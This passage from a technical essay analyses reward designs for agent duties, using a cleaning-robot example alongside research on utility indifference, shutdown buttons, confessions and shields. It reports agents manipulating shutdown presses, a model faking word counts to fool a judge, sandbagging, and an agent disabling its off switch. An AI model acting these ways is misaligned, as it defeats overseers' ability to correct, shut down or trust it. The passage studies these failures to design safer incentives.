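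The household can make this payment without inspecting the floor, but the robot keeps it even if it never mops. If the household catches a neglected spill with probability d, ignoring a spill is worth 4 − 10d to the robot, which is positive when d is below 0.4. At d = 0.3, the robot ignores every spill and gains 1 from each on average. If the household instead paid a bonus of 4 for finished work, the robot would mop, because ignoring the spill would be worth −3. Payment at the trigger therefore needs more reliable enforcement than payment on completion.

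The robot can also gain by waiting. In the earlier example of a penalty due ten steps after the spill, putting off the mopping reduced the discounted effort to about 1.5. An immediate payment of 4 would leave that robot about 2.5 better off.

### When the estimate is wrong

An error in the estimated effort shifts the trigger value by the same amount. If g is 4 but mopping takes only 2, each spill is worth +2 to the robot. If mopping takes 6, each spill is worth −2, though the robot still mops to avoid the penalty of 10.

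As the robot gets better at mopping, the designer could measure the effort again and lower the payment, but the robot would then gain by mopping inefficiently during the measurement. Suppose the household measures effort over ten spills and fixes the payment for the next hundred. A robot that could mop each spill with an effort of 2 but uses 4 wastes 20 units of effort during the measurement and gains 200 afterwards. Only an agent whose planning covers both periods has a reason to do this, so the designer can trust the measurement less when the agent is more farsighted.

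Another option is to continually recalculate the payment from the agent's own estimate of its future reward. Many reinforcement-learning agents already keep such estimates to choose their actions. The best-developed theory of this method concerns an agent that people may want to switch off.

### The shutdown button

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI with something to lose could take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to the detonation.

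Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) built a small model of this idea in *Corrigibility*. The agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent earns its ordinary reward. If they do, it earns a fixed payoff for shutting down. The press is the trigger, and shutting down is the response. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will give up some ordinary reward to make a press less likely if the payoff is too low, or more likely if the payoff is too high.

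For example, suppose ordinary operation is worth 100 and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent can give up 1 unit of ordinary reward to raise or lower the chance of a press by ten percentage points. If x is the payoff for shutting down, the agent has the following options.

| What the agent does | Chance of a press | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 50% | 50 + 0.5x |
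| Discourages a press | 40% | 59.4 + 0.4x |
| Provokes a press | 60% | 39.6 + 0.6x |

The agent discourages a press when x is below 94, provokes one when x is above 104, and works normally in between. If the agent had to give up only 0.1 of ordinary reward to shift the chance of a press, the safe range would shrink to 99.4–100.4. Soares and colleagues likewise note that the payoff has to be more exact as manipulation becomes easier. They also warn that an agent that seeks shutdown but can't reach the button might deliberately cause harm to make the programmers press it.

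*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) nevertheless defends building agents that want to be shut down. Such an agent would press its own shutdown button if it could, and the paper argues that the danger of it manipulating people into pressing the button is not so serious. The paper also regards the behaviour as a tripwire, since an AI that worked out how to escape human control would shut down instead of harming anyone. This defence depends on the trigger being safe. Shutdown is safe because a machine that switches itself off does no further damage, but the defence does not extend to a robot that seeks spills, which would keep wetting the floor.

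### Compensation that follows the agent's prospects

A fixed payoff may be right when the designer sets it and wrong later. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. It can now expect much more from ordinary operation, so it has a reason to prevent its shutdown. They therefore examine a variation on Armstrong's technique, which adds this payment when the programmers press the button:

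payment = E[ordinary reward | no press] − E[shutdown reward | press]

Both averages take the agent's first action as given. The first term adds what the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts what it expects to earn by shutting down. The agent can't change the payment after the press, so it still does best to shut down. It now expects the same total with or without a press, and Soares and colleagues prove that it won't give up anything, however small, to change the chance of one.

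For the robot, the payment would be its expected reward with a dry floor minus its expected reward with a wet one. When the effort of mopping falls from 4 to 2, so does the payment, and the robot still neither gains nor loses from a spill.

The designer has to compare what the agent expects if the event happens with what it expects if it doesn't, rather than start from a point where the event has already happened. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version of indifference for machines that learn people's goals by working with them. That version compensates the agent for what it would expect once it has reached the state where the button applies, so the agent may still have a reason to avoid that state. Similarly, if a spill soils the robot's wheels and lowers its reward by 1 whether or not it mops, a payment of 4 for mopping still leaves each spill worth −1 to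 the robot.

### What an indifferent agent neglects

Exact compensation removes the agent's reason to prepare for the event. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent could make the machinery stop safely when someone presses the shutdown button. But if this takes any effort at all, the agent does better to leave it out, because the payment would make up for the worse shutdown, however bad it was.

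The same problem arises with the robot's mop. Suppose keeping the mop in the kitchen takes an effort of 0.1 a day. Cleaning up a spill takes 4 with the mop there and 9 with the mop in the attic. The payment equals the effort of cleaning up in either case, so the robot leaves the mop in the attic to save the daily effort. If it throws the mop away, it can expect a penalty of 10 for every spill, but the payment also rises to 10, so it loses nothing by never mopping.

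A fixed payment of 4 would give the robot a reason to keep the mop within reach, because it would bear any extra effort itself. But if it found an easier way to clean, it would profit from spills. Rewarding preparation means letting the robot keep what it saves, and those savings can make a spill worth causing. The designer could base the payment on the average effort of other robots of the same model. Each robot would have a reason to prepare, but those better prepared than average would still gain from spills.

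*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which utility indifference makes an agent follow shutdown instructions. Among other things, people must stay vigilant and remain able to shut the agent down, and the agent must lose nothing by being cautious. The agent must also be able to obey when instructed, no matter how it behaved earlier, which is a condition that a robot that has thrown away its mop does not meet.

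With a trigger value of zero, the robot also has no reason to prevent accidents, so it hurries with the tray.

Soares and colleagues found a further defect, which they call managing the news. Suppose an agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it can build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only on heads, so the expected reward without a press is 10. The compensation formula gives the agent the same amount after a press, so it expects 10 and builds the arm. Soares and colleagues suggest that calculating what would have happened without the press, instead of averaging over the cases without one, might fix this. They think the neglect of preparation is harder to fix because it follows from the balancing itself.

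A reference page, also called *Utility indifference*, reports that Yudkowsky and Fallenstein objected to the minus sign in the formula because it makes the payment rise as the agent's prospects after the press get worse. A robot with such a payment would gain by making mopping look harder than it is.

### A robot that hands out wristbands

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that causes the event that triggers its own duty. At the door of a concert, the robot should give wristbands only to people old enough to drink. Half of the concertgoers are old enough, and judging by a person's looks gives the right answer two times in three. The robot loses 1 each time it asks for identification. A human also checks 1% of the people it didn't ask, and the robot loses 1 if the check reveals a mistake. Later, the robot works at the bar,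 where it earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

The robot expects about 0.50 per person over the evening if it goes by people's looks at the door, and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband. The second is therefore the best policy, because each wristband lets the robot sell another drink.

One remedy is to give the robot a corrective payment when it moves from the door to the bar. The payment equals what the robot could still have expected to earn at the door minus what it expects to earn at the bar. An extra wristband raises its bar earnings and lowers the payment by the same amount. At the door, the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and at the bar it still serves everyone who has one.

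Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this arrangement isn't stable, because an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction, and so has no reason to leave it in place. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full later reward, so that the agent keeps a small stake in that reward.

The designer of the cleaning robot could similarly leave part of the effort uncompensated. If the payment covers 90% of the effort, a spill is worth −0.4 to a robot with its mop in the kitchen and −0.9 to one with its mop in the attic. The difference of 0.5 makes the daily effort of 0.1 worthwhile if the robot expects a spill more often than once every five days. But these losses are too small to make it carry the tray carefully. By the earlier figures, the robot stops hurrying only if a spill is worth less than −3, so the payment would have to cover less than a quarter of the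 effort. That would restore most of the robot's reason to avoid the duty.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose basing the reward on events the agent can't influence. In one version, the robot earns its bar reward only for customers whose identification a human has checked, and the reward depends on the customer's real age. For spills, the household could give a bonus only for mopping up puddles it had poured itself. If the household poured 40% of the spills and the robot couldn't tell which, the bonus would have to exceed 10 to outweigh an effort of 4. The robot would earn nothing from its own spills, but it would know which those were, so it would mop them up only to avoid a penalty.

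### Hints that cancel out

Designers often add small intermediate rewards to help an agent learn a difficult task. This is called reward shaping, and if these rewards are badly chosen, they can become the agent's main source of reward. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for progress. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the extra reward repeatedly.

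Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, explain well-known failures of this sort and show how to avoid them. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, the hint is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

as the lecture notes *Inverse RL* write it. Returning to an earlier state cancels what the agent gained by leaving it.

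For the robot, suppose a dry floor has a potential of 10 and a wet floor 0, with γ = 0.9.

| Floor before | Floor after | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | Dry | −1 |
| Dry | Wet | −10 |
| Wet | Dry | +9 |
| Wet | Wet | 0 |

A robot that spills and then mops receives −10 for the spill and, one step later, 9 for mopping, which is discounted to 8.1, for a total of −1.9. A robot that keeps the floor dry for the same two steps receives −1 at each step, with the second discounted to −0.9, so its total is also −1.9. The hints therefore give the robot no reason to cause spills.

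These payments also give the robot no lasting reason to mop. A robot that starts with a wet floor gets 9 for mopping, but it then loses 1 at every later step with a dry floor, and those losses add up to 9 after discounting. Mopping therefore totals zero, the same as leaving the floor wet forever. If mopping takes any effort and the designer has set no penalty or bonus, the best policy is still to leave the puddle.

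Over an endless run, potential-based hints change the total reward of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy with them is also the best without them. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to describe all the changes to a reward that preserve optimal policies.

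Potential-based shaping therefore can't enforce a duty that the underlying reward leaves unrewarded, and it can't repair a bad incentive. If the robot earns a bonus of 10 for mopping, it still nets 5 from each spill it causes, whatever potentials the designer adds. Compensation at the trigger works because the robot keeps it, whereas the robot eventually loses any reward it gains from shaping.

The hints can still speed up learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that they have the same effect on learning as starting the agent with different estimates of how good each action is. In Pac-Man, agents had trouble learning a duty when the penalty came long after they neglected it. A lower potential while the duty is open would give them a signal as soon as they fulfilled it, without changing which policy is best.

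### Planning as if no duty will arise

A designer can also leave the payments alone and change how the agent plans. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) did this in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, with agents that harvest apples beside a river. The river gets dirty over time, which slows the apples' growth. Some rules are prohibitions, and others are duties with a trigger and a time limit. For example, an agent in the cleaner's role must clean the river within 20 steps of finding it more than 30% polluted.

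The agents have two planning modes. In the first, they collect rewards and respect prohibitions, but ignore any duty that might arise later. When an event triggers a duty, they switch to the second mode and plan the best way to fulfil it, counting the effort, any violated prohibitions and a reward of 1 for success, but not the apples they could be collecting. If several duties are open, they fulfil them in the order in which they arose.

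This planner never includes the reward of 1 in its ordinary plans, so the agent has no reason either to dirty the river in order to clean it or to avoid the duty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan introduced the two modes because duties that extend over time are hard to plan for, not to remove these incentives, but the result resembles utility indifference. Soares and colleagues prove that, until the button is pressed, an agent with their compensation term acts as if it never will be. The planner likewise acts as if no duty will ever arise, and it needs no estimate of the response cost.

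It also neglects the same things. A household robot that planned this way would keep its mop in the attic and might start a long errand just before a predictable spill. Fulfilling duties in order of arrival creates another problem. Suppose the robot has half an hour to wipe up a puddle, which takes five minutes, and then a pan on the stove needs attention within two minutes. The robot finishes the puddle first and reaches the pan too late. A planner that looked ahead would go to the stove first.

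The experiments show that agents can work this way, but they don't compare the planner with a farsighted one. With the five rules in force, the group collected more reward than with no rules, and fewer of its apple fields dried out. In another test, agents had to learn the rules from each other as new agents replaced those that died. They didn't reliably pass on the duties, even when each agent lived for 600 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest this was partly because the agents chose again every ten steps which uncertain rules to follow. If an agent's new choice left out a duty it was still fulfilling, the agent dropped the duty and went back to collecting apples. An agent that switches modes when a duty arises also has to stay in the second mode until it has fulfilled the duty.

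### Paying for an honest report in every episode

A duty to report one's own misconduct is hard to reward because the misconduct triggers the duty. If a designer rewards a language model for each admission, the model earns more when it has misconduct to admit. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes rewarding honesty instead. After the model answers a user, it can be asked for a confession, a second output that lists the instructions the model should have followed and whether it did. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, whether or not there is anything to confess.

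Suppose an accepted confession earns r. Let q₁ be the chance that the judge accepts a true admission of misconduct, and q₀ the chance that it accepts a true report of good conduct. For an honest model, misconduct changes the expected reward for the confession by

r(q₁ − q₀)

This is zero if the judge is equally good at recognizing both, but it may not be. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that admissions are easy to verify because the judge only has to check one specific fault instead of searching the whole answer for problems. If true reports of good conduct are harder to confirm, q₁ is larger than q₀. With r = 10 and acceptance rates of 95% and 90%, misconduct would be worth an extra 0.5.

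OpenAI closes this gap by applying the confession's reward only to the confession, so training doesn't reinforce a bad answer for leading to an easy admission. Rewarding accuracy in every episode removes most of the gain from misconduct, and separating the rewards keeps the rest from reinforcing the answer. However, the same network produces both outputs, so training on one could still affect the other in ways this calculation doesn't include.

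The separation also lets the model keep whatever it earned by misbehaving. Barak and colleagues compare the confession to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep the proceeds. If the designer took those proceeds away after an admission, the model would have a reason to hide what it did. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

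OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. On average across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. In another experiment, the model had to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words in turn, and a judge that was bad at counting scored both the answer and the confession. The model learned to fool the judge by labelling its sentences with false word counts. Yet its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. Barak and colleagues' explanation is that cheating may be an easier way to earn the first reward when a correct answer is hard to produce, but honesty is the simplest way to earn the second because admitting a known failure is easy. The experiment doesn't show whether confession training made cheating more or less common, since the judge rewarded cheating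 anyway.

The results were weaker for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The model did worse on this measure after a later round of training. In most of the failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models.

In the online discussion of the article by Barak and colleagues, one reader doubted that models would confess to subtle tampering. Suppose the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering by itself, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding the model's explanation and marking it as inaccurate. The model then does better by confessing some minor faults and leaving out the serious one. The reader suggested a large extra reward that grows with the severity of the worst fault the model accurately confesses. Under this bonus encoding, a model could earn more reward by doing something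 worse, and only the separation between the two rewards would keep training from encouraging this. In reply, the researchers described a heavy penalty for leaving tampering out of the confession, which gives the model a reason to report what it did without increasing its reward for worse conduct.

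## Rewarding states or imposing constraints instead

The rewards and penalties considered so far all follow from an event, whether the spill, the cleanup or the missed deadline. A designer could instead reward the condition the duty protects, such as a dry floor. The textbook favors this kind of measure for its vacuum cleaner. A designer could also stop trading the duty against housework, either by limiting how often the robot may neglect the duty or by forcing it to respond.

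### A reward for every step with a dry floor

Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step at which the floor is dry, on top of its reward for housework. The satisfaction encoding would also pay it while a puddle lay on the floor before the deadline, but this reward stops as soon as the floor is wet. Wiping takes three steps, and a person wipes the floor after ten steps if the robot hasn't. Without discounting, a spill changes the robot's total by

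wipe at once: −4 − 3 = −7

leave it: −10

The robot therefore wipes the floor. If it tips over a glass itself, it loses 1 for tipping the glass and then the same 7, for a total of 8. Each repetition loses another 8, because cleaning can restore the reward for a dry floor but not increase it.

The reward also gives the robot less reason to evade the duty. If a sensor outside its control measures the floor, the robot loses 10 for a spill it never notices and 7 for one it wipes up, so it has a reason to look for spills. Waiting in the hall doesn't help, and handing the tray to a guest helps only if the guest is less likely to spill it. The designer also doesn't need an automaton, since the reward depends only on the floor's current state.

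But each spill still lowers the robot's total, as it does under a penalty. If the robot earns w for each dry step and the floor stays wet for n steps, the trigger value is

T = −(c + nw)

In this example the trigger value is −7, compared with −4 under a penalty, so the robot has more reason to prevent spills, including in ways that would annoy the household. Suppose the children have a 30% chance of spilling something at breakfast, and the robot can shut them out of the kitchen with an effort of 0.5. Shutting the door gains it 1.6 on average, compared with 0.7 under a penalty that applies to every neglected spill. The designer can counter this by also giving the robot a reward of more than 1.6 for a breakfast eaten in the kitchen, so that it leaves the door open. But the designer would have to anticipate not only breakfast but everything else that people do in rooms where things spill.

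The trigger value is negative here because a spill damages the condition that earns the reward. An event that creates a rewarded condition can have a positive trigger value. For example, if landowners were paid more each year for each woodpecker colony on their land than they lost in timber income, the birds' arrival would make them better off.

As under the satisfaction encoding, the robot can gain by making its shift longer. Deducting 1 for each wet step removes that incentive, but then the robot may gain by ending its shift while the floor is wet.

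### A charge for every step of delay

A per-step penalty applies only while a duty is pending. Suppose the robot loses 1 unit of reward for each step from the spill until it starts to wipe or the ten steps run out. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting one step reduces the discounted effort of wiping from 4 to 3.6 but adds a penalty of 1, so the robot starts at once.

This corrects the delay that a distant penalty causes, but it also lowers the trigger value from about −1.5 to −4. The robot wipes the household's floor promptly and has more reason to keep the duty from arising.

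The charge works less well when the robot is running late. If another job has held it up until only four steps remain, the remaining charges total about 3.4, less than the effort of wiping, so the robot does best to leave the puddle. A separate penalty at the deadline would solve this.

In the closest published model, the maintenance obligation of Neufeld and colleagues, each further step of neglect counts as a new violation. But if the duty begins only when the robot notices the spill, the robot can avoid the entire penalty by not looking. A reward based on the state of the floor doesn't have this weakness.

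### Limiting the number of violations

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on violations instead of choosing a penalty. Let rₜ be the task reward at step t, and let vₜ be 1 if a duty goes unfulfilled at that step and 0 otherwise. The agent has to

maximize E[ Σ γᵗrₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗvₜ ] ≤ D

where D is the limit. A common way to solve this uses the Lagrangian, which combines the goal and the constraint in one expression:

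E[ Σ γᵗ(rₜ − λvₜ) ] + λD

During training, the agent learns to maximize the expression for the current value of the multiplier λ. The algorithm then raises λ if the agent violates the duty more often than D allows, and lowers it, though never below zero, if the agent stays below the limit. The agent's behaviour doesn't affect the last term, λD, so at each stage the agent is maximizing its task reward minus λ for each violation, as in the penalty encoding, except that the algorithm finds the size of the penalty.

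The robot's incentives therefore stay the same. If wiping never fails, λ has to reach 4 before the robot wipes the floor, and the trigger value is then −4. However, the method helps the designer avoid setting the penalty too high. When one attempt in five fails, λ only has to rise just above 5, which gives a trigger value of about −5 instead of the −24 under a penalty of 100.

This advantage disappears if the limit is too strict. In the earlier drinks example, a careful robot has a spill on one evening in ten. If it fails to wipe up one spill in five, it neglects a spill once in 50 evenings on average. If the limit is set at that rate, λ can settle just above 5, and the robot serves drinks every evening.

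If the designer halves the limit to one neglected spill in 100 evenings, the robot can no longer meet it just by being careful. The algorithm raises λ to 65, where the trigger value is −17 and the robot gains nothing by serving. The robot then meets the limit by refusing to serve on half of the evenings. The designer asked only for fewer neglected spills, but the robot can reduce them further only by serving fewer drinks.

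### Requiring a fulfilment rate

A household might instead require the robot to fulfil a certain share of its duties. Suppose the robot cleans up 14 of the 20 spills in a month, or 70%. The other six are oil on a rug, and each would take 7 to clean up. The household now requires 90%.

The robot can meet the 90% requirement by cleaning up four of the six oil spills, which brings it to 18 duties out of 20 and takes 28 units of effort. It can also meet the requirement by leaving all six, making 40 trivial spills and cleaning those up, which brings it to 54 duties out of 60. If dripping a little water and wiping it up takes 0.5 units, the 40 trivial spills take only 20. The second option takes less effort, but it leaves all six oil spills on the rug and wets the floor three times as often.

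The 40 spills are a case of what Alcaraz and colleagues call norm avoidance. The Lagrangian shows where the incentive comes from. Let F be the number of duties fulfilled and N the number triggered. The requirement is F ≥ 0.9N, which adds

λ(F − 0.9N)

to the agent's reward. A neglected duty therefore lowers its total by 0.9λ, and a fulfilled one raises it by 0.1λ. The constraint contains a bonus as well as a penalty, although the designer never chose to pay one.

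The robot will clean up the oil only if λ reaches 7, which gives it a bonus of 0.7 for each fulfilled duty. At that bonus, it also gains from making any spill that takes less than 0.7 to make and clean up. Because trivial spills are available at 0.5 each, λ never has to rise above 5, so the robot has no reason to clean up the oil.

A stricter rate makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. At 90%, the robot needs ten trivial spills to make up for each oil spill it would otherwise have to clean up. At 99%, it needs a hundred, so the trick is still worthwhile if a trivial spill takes less than 0.07. Only a rate of 100% makes the trick impossible, and a robot that sometimes fails can't reach that rate.

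A limit on the number of neglected spills avoids the problem, because causing extra spills doesn't let the robot neglect more of them. A limit on the rate can also work if the robot can't increase the rate's denominator. When Neufeld and colleagues scored their Pac-Man agents, they divided each norm's violations by the largest number possible in a game, not by the number of times the duty arose. The household could also calculate the rate only from spills it had poured itself, as long as the robot couldn't tell which those were.

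### Putting the duty before everything else

A designer may think that no amount of reward should justify violating a duty. Under strict priority, the agent considers its task reward only after minimizing violations, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, trained a Pac-Man agent this way and found that it learned to comply regardless of the size of the punishment.

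Strict priority makes the robot wipe up every spill, however much effort that takes. But it also affects whether the robot risks causing a spill. If wiping never fails, serving drinks and staying in the dock both lead to zero violations, so the robot serves because that earns more task reward. If one wiping attempt in five fails, serving carries a small risk of a violation that staying in the dock avoids, so the robot never serves, however large the reward for serving.

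Neufeld and colleagues describe a self-driving car that never leaves the garage because every trip brings some chance of a collision. The car also never has to stop for a pedestrian or make way for an ambulance, since those duties arise only when it is driving.

To weaken the strict ranking of their 2025 method, Neufeld and colleagues score a policy in the 2026 paper by

average reward / highest possible reward + Σ bʷ × compliance

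with one term in the sum for each norm. Compliance is 1 when the agent never violates the norm and 0 when it violates it as often as possible. The exponent w is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms, and two norms can share a rank. If b is large enough, the score reproduces a strict ranking, and a smaller b weakens it. The researchers use the score only to choose the penalties, so the agents don't maximize it themselves.

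The parked car shows how much depends on b. Suppose avoiding collisions is the only norm, with rank 1, and a trip ends in a collision with probability ε. Staying in the garage scores b, and driving scores 1 + b(1 − ε), so driving is better when

b < 1/ε

If one trip in 10,000 ends in a collision, the car leaves the garage for any b below 10,000. At b = 10, the value used in the Pac-Man search, driving would score higher than staying in the garage even if nearly one trip in ten ended in a collision. A value that works in a game could be far too lenient for a car, so the designer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable for a trip.

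Neufeld and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were to b when Pac-Man's duty to eat a ghost ranked above the ban on eating any but the blue one. As b rose towards a strict ranking, violations of the duty fell only slightly, but compliance with the ban became much worse. The score rose because Pac-Man earns points for eating the banned ghosts.

This supports the weaker ranking, though the test reused trials from a search tuned to b = 10, so better penalties may exist for other values. The final runs also included an alternative set of penalties. With the PPO algorithm, these led to slightly more violations of the duty (0.068 per game instead of 0.048) and fewer of the ban (0.34 instead of 0.40). With DQN, they cut violations of both norms by more than half. Some of the apparent conflict between norms may therefore come from penalties that suit the algorithm badly.

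Weakening the ranking makes the penalty finite, so other goals can outweigh it and the car leaves the garage. The agent still has a reason to avoid the trigger, because it loses something whenever a duty arises that it might fail to fulfil.

### Forcing the response

The designer can also let the agent pursue its task and step in only when a duty is open. A shield is a program that monitors an agent's actions and overrides those that would break a rule. Most shields enforce bans, which only requires blocking the forbidden action, but to enforce a duty to respond, a shield must make the required response happen.

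*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that can do this for agents that choose their actions partly at random. The shield counts how often the agent has passed up a required action. Each time, it adds a fixed amount to that action's probability and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. It also rules out any action whose probability falls below a threshold. The count returns to zero once the agent takes the required action.

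Suppose the robot would wipe up a spill 10% of the time and keep dusting 90% of the time. If the shield adds 1 for each missed chance, the probability of wiping rises to 55% after one miss and 85% after five. With a threshold of 5%, wiping becomes certain after 17 misses. If the shield adds only 0.1 each time, that takes 170 misses.

Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded agent meets its specification whenever it starts from a state where the specification can be met. They also prove that, if the specification can be met from every state, a gentle enough setting keeps the agent's discounted reward as close as the designer likes to that of the original policy. But the proof relies on leaving the early part of the run almost unchanged, so the agent keeps its reward by putting off the required action. That delay may be acceptable when a robot has to visit a charging station now and then,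 but not when it has to clean up a spill within ten minutes. The designer can instead write the deadline into the rule, which turns the duty into a ban on letting the deadline pass while the floor is wet. An ordinary shield can enforce this ban by making the robot start while it still has just enough time to finish.

Whether the agent tries to avoid being forced depends first on when the designer adds the shield. Anand and colleagues add theirs after training. A robot trained only on housework has never lost reward by mopping, so it has no learned reason to cause spills or to avoid the duty. It will also hurry with the tray, as any robot does when spills don't affect its reward.

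If the shield is active during training, what the agent learns depends on the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, proved that Q-learning can ignore overrides. It values each state as if the agent were free to take the best action in the next one, even if a supervisor would replace that action. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, however, take overrides into account. In a small test, an agent trained by direct search disabled its off switch, and a Q-learning agent did not.

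In the robot example, a Q-learner of this kind would value an open duty as though the robot could carry on with the housework, so the trigger value would be zero. A direct search would learn that every spill leads to forced mopping, which lowers its reward by 4, so it would avoid spills just as it does under a penalty. PPO estimates values from what happened after each action, so its estimates would probably reflect the mopping too.

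Q-learning stays indifferent only if the agent records the action it actually carried out. If it instead records the action it chose and treats the mopping as something that happened next, it learns to avoid spills. It also learns to avoid them if the designer removes the forbidden actions from its options and the algorithm uses only those that remain.

The proof also assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A shield that always forces the robot to mop prevents it from learning the value of ignoring a spill. The designer would have to let the robot ignore some spills during training, preferably in a simulator.

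A shield can only force an action that is still possible. Anand and colleagues' shield adapts to a broken actuator by removing the lost action from the robot's options. An agent that expects to be forced to mop could exploit this by throwing away the mop.

### The encodings and remedies compared

The table applies if responding takes effort and the agent responds when a duty arises. The trigger value is for an event, such as a spill, that damages the condition the duty protects.

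| Encoding or remedy | Trigger value | Remaining incentive | What the designer must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for fulfilment | Positive if the bonus exceeds the response cost | Cause events, especially easy ones | Real responses to real events |
| Penalty for failure | Negative | Prevent events or evade the duty | Neglected events, including those the agent didn't notice |
| Reward whenever the rule holds | Negative | Avoid events and prolong the run | Whether the agent has broken the rule, at every step |
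| Bonus or compensation that offsets the effort | Zero if exact | Neglect prevention, and often preparation | The response cost and failure rate of each case |
| Bonus plus a charge for events the agent caused | Positive for accidents, negative for its own if the charge is high enough | Cause events in ways that are hard to trace | Who or what caused each event |
| Reward for the protected state | Negative | Prevent events by any means, such as keeping people away | The state itself, wherever it matters |
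| Running charge for an open duty | Negative | Respond quickly or avoid the trigger | When each duty began and ended |
| Limit on violations | Negative | Avoid the trigger, and refuse the task if the limit is strict | The number of neglected events |
| Required fulfilment rate | Positive for trivial events, negative for costly ones | Cause trivial events to make up for neglected ones | Which events the agent didn't cause |
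| Strict priority | Negative, and without limit if responses can fail | Refuse any task that might lead to a violation | The chance of a violation after each action |
| Forced response | Zero if the agent doesn't anticipate it, otherwise negative | Neglect prevention, or avoid the trigger and disable the response | When a duty is open, and whether the agent can still respond |
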